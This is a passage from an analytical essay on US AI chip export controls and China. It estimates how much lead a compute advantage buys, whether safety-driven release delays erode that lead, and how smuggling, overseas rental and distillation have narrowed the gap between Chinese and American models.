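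By the same arithmetic, if the controls keep the compute ratio at 10x when it would otherwise fall to 2x, they preserve 14 months of lead at 4x a year, 7 months at 16x and 5 months at 50x. At the current best guess of 50x, the controls could offset about five months of delay, as long as they make that much difference to the ratio.

Alexander's estimate partly hides the effect of delay. The people he consulted meant their 1 per cent of training costs to include delay, but at any of these growth rates that amount is worth less than three days of lead. A test that held up a release for two weeks would lose several times as much lead. None of the requirements he lists is a waiting period, and developers can run many tests while finishing a model, so his estimate may be fair for the laws he had in mind. But it is little help in estimating how much lead a developer would lose by deciding that a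 model is too dangerous to release.

How much a hold reduces the country's lead also depends on which activities it stops. A developer that delays only a model's release can still use the model for its own research, and the government can use it too. Customers get the model later, but the country's best model is still ahead of China's best. A rule that delays every release by six months shortens the lead in released models by six months for as long as the rule lasts, but the delays do not accumulate.

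Stopping development sets a developer back more, but the developer could recover some of the loss if it kept buying chips. It would resume with the same compute advantage, which it could use for its next large training run. If the pause reduced its revenue enough that it bought fewer chips, the loss would last longer.

### Six months out of a shorter lead

Holding an American model back for six months would cut the two-year lead in Amodei's example to 18 months, and would cut a twelve-month lead to six months. If the lead were six months, the American model and an equally good Chinese one would come out at the same time. If it were three months, the Chinese model would come out three months before the American one.

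The plan runs into problems before the lead reaches zero, because a hold that leaves the United States only one month ahead may bring back the race pressure that the lead was supposed to relieve. Using a quarter of the lead, as in Amodei's example, would be safer, but that allows three months from a twelve-month lead, about six weeks from a six-month lead and about three weeks from a three-month lead. Three weeks is enough for some tests before release, but not for finding a serious flaw, retraining the model and testing it again.

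Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, so the current gap is much closer to the six-month case than to Amodei's two years. Reaching two years with chips alone would be hard. At 4x growth a year, a two-year lead needs a compute ratio of 16x, which seems achievable, but it needs 256x at 16x growth and 2,500x at 50x growth. IFP's most favourable projection for 2026, which assumed no chip exports to China and no smuggling, had the United States adding 31 times as much compute as China. If that ratio lasted, it would give a lead of 10 to 11 months at 50x growth.

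Anthropic's later target of 12 to 24 months also relied on stopping distillation. A Chinese developer that cannot learn from American models improves more slowly and takes longer to catch up. If stopping distillation reduced the developer's growth in effective compute from 50x to 10x a year, a compute ratio of 10x would give a lead of a full year.

A developer also has to decide on a hold before it knows how long its lead is. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. A model can do well on general benchmarks and still be behind at hacking, so the release did not prove him wrong. But a developer that had started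 a six-month hold that May, counting on a lead of close to twelve months, would have had reason to reconsider by the end of July.

### What a month of lead is worth

When progress speeds up, a given compute ratio amounts to a lead of fewer months, but each month contains more progress. Effective compute rises by about 12 per cent a month if it grows 4x a year, and by nearly 40 per cent a month if it grows 50x a year. Amodei suggested that a tenfold increase in training cost may correspond to the difference in skill between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. If a tenfold increase in effective compute does the same, the field takes 20 months to make that improvement at 4x a year and 7 months at 50x.

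Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. A one-month lead therefore amounts to more than twice as large a gap on the index as it would at the slower pace.

Faster progress is a reason to value a lead more and to be more reluctant to give it up. A country seven months ahead in a fast-moving field may have a large military or scientific advantage, but a developer that waits for six of those months gives up most of it.

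The trade-off would become much harsher if AI systems took over AI research. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model in which near-superintelligent AIs increase the supply of research talent a thousandfold. Research would go only about 25 times faster, because a shortage of compute would still limit experiments. A six-month pause at that speed would give up more than 12 years of progress at the old rate.

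It is uncertain whether AI research can speed itself up in this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked when progress would keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of compute yields on those tasks both have to increase quickly enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the remaining human work limits the pace. If it can do nearly all of them but inefficiently, a fixed stock of chips can't do enough research to sustain the acceleration.

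Tadepalli expressed each condition as a return on research effort, and both returns must exceed 1 for acceleration to occur. The estimates were 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for efficiency was 0.45 to 2.52, so that return could easily be above or below 1. Acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. That figure may be too high because the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, which is the shortage that AI Futures Project thought would matter most.

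If acceleration began, the formula for the lead would no longer apply, because it holds only when the growth rate is constant and both sides share methods. The side with more chips could run more AI researchers and might pull away even if the compute ratio stayed the same. A head start of a few months would then be extremely valuable, just when the case for careful testing was strongest because nobody had seen such systems before.

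### Two objections to the comparison

All these ratios compare countries, although it is individual companies that train models. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of 5x. Google, probably the best-supplied American company, had about 15 per cent of the world total and did not use all of it for AI. The group supposed that China might pool 10 per cent of the world's chips in one national project, while the leading American company had 15 to 20 per cent. The ratio between the two leading projects would then be 1.5x to 2x. At 50x growth a year, that is a lead of one to two months, so a six-month hold would leave the United States well behind.

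For now, the American lead is often larger between individual companies than between the two countries. In the AI Futures estimates, OpenAI had 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The leading American companies' share of the world's chips is also growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. The objection concerns what China could do if its government decided to pool the country's compute.

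A country's total compute is still the right measure of how much AI it can use. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on the compute available to run them. With ten times the compute, the United States could run far more of them even if Chinese models were equally good, and holding back one new model would not change that. Alexander expects China to make up for weaker models by putting them into factories, robots and drones faster than the United States does. If he is right, a few months' lead in models matters less than either side of the safety debate assumes.

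The other objection is that safety advocates will not stop at 2 per cent. A rule that added 10 per cent to training costs would reduce a 10x compute ratio to about 9x and shorten the lead by 25 days at 4x growth, or 9 days at 50x. Ten such rules would double training costs and cut the ratio to 5x, shortening the lead by six months at 4x growth or two months at 50x. That is a serious loss, but less than half of what would be lost through the chip sales Alexander discusses. Safety rules would have to raise training costs far more than this to matter as much as chip policy.

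Demands for more time could quickly use up the American lead. Alexander replies that most people who want to pause AI development want China to pause too, under a treaty. Such a pause would not reduce the lead if both sides kept to it, although China could use the time to improve its chipmaking. A rule that made only American developers wait would directly reduce the lead.

Alexander also argued that safety rules might help the United States against China. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might also prevent an accident that would frighten the government into imposing much heavier ones. He did not estimate how large these benefits would be. But the theft of a single finished frontier model would shrink the United States' lead more than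 all the rules on his list.

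## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI developers?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if the United States had kept selling China its best chips after 2022. Estimates of the controls' effect therefore rely on indirect evidence: what Chinese executives say about chip shortages, how much compute their companies have, and how far their models lag behind American ones. All of this can be misleading, because executives have reasons to exaggerate, a shortage of compute can have other causes, and a model's lag also depends on its developer's talent, money and access to American models.

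### What Chinese executives say

Chinese companies became more specific about the chip shortage in November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and not return to its previous pace until 2028, and that it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Six months earlier, Anthropic had quoted an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

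Chris McGuire, who handled China technology policy in the Biden White House, defended the controls in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion with Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022 but has since come to doubt them. McGuire said that the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba all describe a shortage of compute, and that their AI would be better if they had more. He puts a lot of weight on such remarks.

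That is probably true, but McGuire also said that every American developer is short of compute, so a complaint about scarcity is weak evidence that the controls caused it. An executive who has missed a deadline also has a reason to blame Washington. Chinese officials and state media, by contrast, have an incentive to play down the controls' effects. They tend to call the controls futile, which Anthropic suspects is an attempt to influence American policy.

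On 30 November 2026 the state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". This concession deserves more weight because it goes against the speaker's interest, and it stands out in an article that is mostly an upbeat account of Chinese chipmaking (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

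DeepSeek's actions also point to a compute shortage. In November it cut off long conversations and capped daily use for people who did not pay, to save compute, according to reports cited by Lim (2026) in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*. Such limits are harder to fake than a public statement because they risk driving users away. But American companies limit free use too, so the limits are better evidence of a shortage than of its cause.

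### How much compute Chinese developers have

A tracker cited by EconoTimes puts about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 10 per cent in China. That gives the United States about seven times as much as China, which matches Dan Wang's estimate. A researcher interviewed for the same Bloomberg programme divided the compute inside China into three roughly equal parts: Chinese-made chips, foreign chips bought legally, and smuggled chips. The estimate for smuggled chips is the least certain of the three.

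McGuire compared AI with other Chinese industries to show that the controls are responsible for the gap. China normally expands any industry it cares about very quickly, and it has added huge amounts of electricity supply, which data centres need. Without the controls, he argued, state subsidies would have paid for some of the largest AI data centres in the world. Controlled chips have also become more expensive inside China, which supports his argument because prices would rise if buyers wanted more chips than smugglers could deliver.

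But the controls do not explain the whole ratio. Anthropic, which wants them tightened, also says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to match American spending. They would probably have less compute even without the controls. The Chinese government has made the shortage worse by blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay that draws on reporting by the New York Times and The Information. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but McGuire said in 2026 that he did not think any had arrived.

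The controls have probably still made a significant difference to compute. Chinese companies are paying rising prices for banned chips and renting others abroad, which they would have no reason to do if they could buy what they wanted at home. The controls' share of the 7x ratio can only be guessed. Scott Alexander's comparison assumed that open sales would bring the ratio down to about 2x.

### How far Chinese models lag

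On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, meaning that closed models had first reached its level about three months earlier. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

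Raschka's result covers general ability, while Epoch AI's covers one skill that worries governments more than most. Neither includes closed Chinese models, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so the true lag could be a little shorter. Raschka's comparison also leaves out American models that the public cannot use, and including them would make the lag longer.

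Some analysts measure the gap in scores instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent. These numbers exaggerate the change if the leading models are close to the top of the scale, where they have less room to improve than the followers. Even so, none of these figures suggests that Chinese models fell further behind during the first four years of the controls. Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is seven months, and Raschka's figure is less than half that.

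### Why isn't the lag longer?

A compute ratio of 6x, a little below the estimates above, should produce a lag of about eight months if effective compute grows 16-fold a year, or five and a half months if it grows 50-fold. A ratio of 7x should produce a lag of six to eight months. The table shows the compute ratio that would produce each lag, calculated by reversing the previous section's formula.

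| Lag | Compute ratio at 16x growth a year | Compute ratio at 50x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2x | 2.7x |
| 6 months | 4x | 7x |
| 7 months | 5x | 10x |
| 9 months | 8x | 19x |

Epoch AI's cybersecurity lag is about what a 7x compute ratio would produce, so it needs no special explanation. Raschka's three-month lag is harder to explain, because it is what we would expect if American developers had only two or three times as much compute as Chinese developers. Something must be making up for the remaining factor of roughly two to four.

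**Leaked chips** could account for much of the difference. The estimate of China's compute already includes smuggled chips, but not the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If rental doubled the compute available to Chinese developers, the ratio would fall to 3.5x and the expected lag to between four and five months. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China and used it to train Kimi K3, the model that rivalled the best American ones in July 2026. Kimi K3 is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers could get around the controls, but not that they can keep up without American chips.

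**Distillation** could account for as much or more. Mallaby explained that a developer teaching a model advanced physics may have to pay physicists with doctorates to write and solve problems. Once one company has done this, another can save much of that effort by putting questions to the finished model and training on its answers. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a compute gap by a factor of several. If that is right, distillation would be enough to explain the puzzle without any rented chips. McGuire agreed that it helps a follower stay close, but said that it speeds up only some parts of training and does not supply the compute for running a model.

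The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models is now substantial. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had seen almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, crediting its own improvements to the model's design.

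**Methods spread quickly** because researchers change jobs, read one another's papers and take apart open models. This explains why the lag is no longer than the formula predicts, since the formula assumes that both sides know the same methods. Methods could explain why the lag is shorter only if Chinese developers had better ones than the Americans.

**Serving customers** takes up a large part of American compute, including about half of OpenAI's in 2025. If American developers spent half of their compute on customers and Chinese developers spent almost none, the American-to-Chinese ratio of compute for training and research would be half the ratio of the two countries' total compute. The actual reduction is smaller because Chinese companies also have many users. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. Open weights reduce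 the compute Chinese developers need for customers somewhat, since other companies can run the models on their own hardware.

**Models held back from release** make the public lag shorter than the real one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners, and comparisons of public models leave out such a model until its release. If American developers typically hold back their best models for three months, a public lag of three months means a true lag of about six, which is what the compute ratio predicts. Amodei's plan also calls for such delays, so the public lag may be short partly because American developers are already using their lead to delay releases.

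Rental and distillation seem most important of these, because Chinese developers began to miss deadlines in autumn 2026, when both became harder. Unreleased models may matter nearly as much, but only the companies that have them know how far ahead those models are.

### Have the controls failed, or backfired?

Mallaby began to doubt the controls when DeepSeek produced a strong model after more than two years of them. He did not believe the very low cost the company claimed, and neither did McGuire, who cited private speculation that the real cost was closer to $500 million. But Mallaby thought the model's quality counted against the policy whatever it had cost. He also questioned whether a lead of three to six months matters, since building AI into a law firm's work or a weapons system can take longer. Like Alexander, he thought faster deployment could make up for slightly worse models.

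McGuire replied that a small lead is still worth having, because if China had equally good models and was also quicker to use them, the United States would be behind. He thought China could not overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months, no matter how quickly it deployed its models. The United States does not have such a lead, and he did not claim that it did. He expected the controls to constrain China more over time, because frontier models need more chips every year. A state-backed effort can raise $500 million, but by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

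This prediction needs some care, because people can keep making it however well Chinese developers do. Rising costs alone do not lengthen the lag. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio and the lag stay the same. McGuire's case requires the ratio to widen, and he expects it to because Nvidia is increasing its output and improving its chips faster than Huawei. This depends on how Chinese chipmaking progresses and on the US government closing leaks that he admitted exist. When he spoke, Chinese companies could legally train on American cloud services. Mallaby asked whether that amounted to "a total negation" of the controls, and McGuire said that, given how capable AI had become, he thought so.

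Other critics think the controls have backfired because scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient, as Brookings suggested after DeepSeek's release. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts similarly say that American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese developers take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, notes that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but that analysts do not think this is the only reason the companies have narrowed the gap with American developers.

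Z.AI, for example, had planned to publish GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. When it ran late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

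Anthropic answers that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute rather than replacing it. Suppose American developers have seven times as much compute as a Chinese developer, which then finds a method that makes training three times as efficient. If only the Chinese developer uses the method, the Americans' effective advantage drops to 2.3x and the Chinese developer's lag to about three months. Once the Americans adopt it, their advantage returns to 7x, and both sides train better models than before. To preserve its gain, a Chinese developer therefore has to keep finding new methods or keep them secret. Chinese companies have made secrecy difficult by publishing so much of their work.

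Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and a developer with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research themselves. Z.AI's plans also fit the argument. Even with its efficient design, the company still wants to go beyond 750 billion parameters and finish the larger model.

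The reply is persuasive about the long run, but scarcity could still help Chinese developers for a period, because American companies may be slow to copy a method that they do not urgently need. If open sales would have brought the ratio down from 7x to 2x, the controls cut Chinese developers' relative compute by a factor of 3.5. For the controls to have backfired, scarcity would have to have raised their efficiency relative to the Americans by more than that factor. Nobody has shown an effect close to that size, and Chinese developers would have looked for efficient methods even with more chips, since everyone in the industry wants to spend less.

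The controls could also backfire by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. That could shorten the lead in later years, even if the controls are slowing Chinese developers now.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the two main ways around the controls, distillation and overseas data centres, became much harder to use. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation far more aggressively in September. Parekh reports that Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. On 19 November a new BIS rule began requiring a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American compute in overseas data centres.

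The best-known forecast of the lag comes from DeepSeek researchers, who estimated in internal discussions in October that Chinese models were three to six months behind and could fall nine months behind if American companies stopped distillation completely. Parekh took the nine-month figure from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

Their forecast is about distillation, not chips, and they made it before the government announced the rental rule on 16 November. Later coverage did not keep distillation and chips separate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the nine months in a headline that listed export controls first among the pressures on Chinese developers. According to Tao, CNBC also expected the gap to widen through 2027 and attributed this to limits on both chips and distillation.

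The forecasts that concern chips come from Moonshot and Z.AI, through people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

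One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that better safeguards against distillation had delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5, and that the new limits on compute could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The original delay is therefore mostly evidence about distillation, since the further delay from limits on chips is still only a forecast.

If each new model is as close to the frontier as before, a longer interval between releases adds half the extra time to a company's average lag. A company that releases a model every six months falls up to six months further behind before the next one, or three months on average. With yearly releases the average is six months, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months. China's would grow by less, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others would release models in between. The lag would grow by more if Moonshot's next model were also weaker for lack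 of compute.

These forecasts assume that Chinese companies won't find another way around the controls, but the companies are already looking for one. According to 陳, Moonshot has started to distil models from Google and Meta, has rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The forecasters may also have reasons to sound gloomy, such as persuading Beijing to help them. But DeepSeek's researchers were talking among themselves, so their estimate is more credible than a public statement.

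If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it. The rental rule came about two months after the campaign against distillation. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was stopping all sales to China, and Beijing was discouraging purchases anyway. Attributing the growth to the chip controls alone will require comparing companies that relied mainly on rented chips, as Moonshot did, with companies that relied mainly on distillation.

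Nine months would also be a modest change. It is only two months more than Epoch AI's average since 2023, and less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped tighter controls and an end to distillation would produce.

### Do the controls decide the lead?

Amodei's argument depends on two claims, that the controls determine how much compute Chinese developers have and that compute determines who leads. The evidence supports a weaker version of both. If open sales would have brought the ratio from 7x down to 2x, the formula implies a lag of two to three months without the controls and six to eight months with them, so the controls would account for four to five months of the lag.

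The cybersecurity lag of six to seven months fits that estimate well, but the general lag of three months does not, since it is hardly longer than the formula predicts without controls. The shorter lag does not show that the controls had no effect, because in an open market Chinese developers could also have distilled American models and might have caught up completely. It is more likely that the controls created a lead of several months and that Chinese developers then closed much of it through rental and distillation. If so, compute strongly affects the lead, but American companies' ability to protect their models may matter about as much.

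The size of today's lag matters less to the safety argument than how the lag would change if American developers slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point by dividing Chinese capabilities into two parts. Some are homegrown, from China's own chips, talent and data. Others come from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training environments bought from suppliers and the use of American models in research.

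A developer that depends on American models for its progress will find it harder to overtake them than to follow them. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to distil and might advance by less than six months' worth of progress. A three-month lead could therefore allow a pause of more than three months. But Chinese developers could also use that time to buy chips, improve their own methods and finish distilling the models already on the market. Without a good estimate of how much they can progress without American models, nobody can say how long a pause could last before they took the lead.

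## How many controlled chips reach Chinese developers through smuggling and overseas rental?

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. When Amodei made his argument in early 2025, he assumed these leaks would stay small.

### How smugglers get chips into China

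Nvidia sells many of its data-centre chips through manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers, usually with eight chips in each. A smuggling operation needs a company outside China that can plausibly order such servers, which may be a shell company or a working cloud provider. The company tells the manufacturer that it will use the servers in its own data centre, in Malaysia for example. After delivery, it passes them to brokers, who ship them to China, where resellers find customers. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so the resellers can advertise.

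The manufacturer sees an ordinary order from a country where many companies are building data centres. The buyer lies only about who will use the servers, and an inspector usually has to visit the data centre to find out. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS said some smugglers had prepared for these visits by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and sticking them on other machines. He also said that by mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

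### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from sellers' advertisements, court cases and trade statistics. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave a quantity claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. These claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS thought the data was probably unreliable.

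Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China, a figure that combines two estimates. The first started with allegations in indictments and news reports, which covered chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each probably sold in a year, which gave 700,000.

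| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also took its number of sellers that year from CNAS. Epoch AI's first method also depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions.

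Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is what one would expect if smugglers were hiding shipments from Malaysian customs.

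Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. This figure is well within Epoch AI's range and comes almost a year later, so smuggling may have continued.

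Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but only 3 per cent of the world's. Together, those chips would have had slightly less computing power than Amazon's largest site.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. The US Justice Department accuses several Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which passed them to brokers who sent them on to China. Prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used that many servers. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips. The number of servers that reached China has not yet been proven in court.

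Megaspeed is harder to assess because it had a real business renting out chips. The Singapore-based company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they may also have been in transit, in storage or at another site. Epoch AI's model therefore includes the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none of them.

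In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. Singapore then detained Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. Grunewald writes that the Justice Department then took over the investigation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its own investigation after the lawyer's call and delayed for months a plan to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

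Nobody has an exact count of the controlled chips that reach Chinese developers. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies also rent controlled chips in overseas data centers, including some in Southeast Asia. Smuggling estimates leave out this rented computing power because the chips never enter China, so they understate Chinese developers' total access.

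BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November, about 18 months after the request for records. Anyone supplying them with items covered by American export rules now needs a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not say that any had taken place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

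### Can $10 billion of chips stay hidden?

In January 2025 Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Almost two years later, ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) stated that Chinese companies and the Chinese military had $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips.

That article gives no source for the $10 billion. It may be the sum of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case and the $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments that the article says Megaspeed facilitated. If so, the total is misleading, because Megaspeed kept many of its chips in data centres outside China and rented them out.

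Epoch AI's estimates nevertheless point to a similar amount. Its middle estimate for 2024 and 2025 is about 466,000 physical chips, fewer than the 660,000 H100-equivalents because many were newer and faster than the H100. They would have cost about $12 billion at $25,000 a chip, roughly the price in two older cases on Epoch AI's list, or about $15 billion at the roughly $31,000 implied by the Supermicro case. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 211,000 chips, would have cost about $5 billion at the lower price.

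Amodei therefore probably underestimated how much trade could escape the controls. The same estimates imply that smugglers moved about $4 billion of chips in 2024, before he made the claim. The Financial Times later reported that more than $1 billion worth reached China between April and July 2025.

Amodei was closer to the truth about how much smuggling could stay secret. The gap in Malaysia's trade figures is public, and journalists and prosecutors found the largest alleged schemes, though mostly after the chips had gone. When the authorities catch a repeat offender, they may learn about years of past shipments, so the share of smuggling that is eventually discovered can be much higher than the share that is stopped. Only stopping shipments preserves the lead that Amodei wants export controls to protect.

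He also did not consider that $10 billion of smuggling could consist of many smaller operations. A network that moves $100 million of chips has to hide only its own trade, and Allen's testimony suggests that several such networks were operating at the same time.

His more important prediction was that the controls would keep China from getting millions of chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled by the end of 2025 is still below that level, and even the top of its range is about 1.1 million. But frontier training needs more chips every year, so smugglers would have to keep increasing their shipments to have the same effect on the compute ratio. Whether they can do so depends largely on enforcement. In November 2026, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's newest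 chips, had risen to $2.8 million. This suggests that smuggled chips were already in short supply.

### What Nvidia says

According to Grunewald, Jensen Huang spent years denying that there was any evidence of chip smuggling, including in May 2025, the month investigators asked for the Megaspeed records. By December 2026 his defence was narrower, and he told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

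The Supermicro indictment and the plea deal in another case on Epoch AI's list make the first statement hard to defend. The second could be true even if smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, because a company that sells to an apparently lawful buyer may not know that the buyer is lying. Nvidia can also point to the checks it made. Its staff counted the servers at Megaspeed's sites, and it eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. In another case, a broker arranged a $120 million order large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia, partly to make sure that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted.

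Nvidia earns money from a server whether the buyer uses it in Malaysia or sends it to China. This incentive does not show that the company knew about any particular shipment, but it is a good reason for the government not to rely on Nvidia's own inspections.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could legally rent chips located in other countries. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein. For example, a company in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to buy them.

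*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

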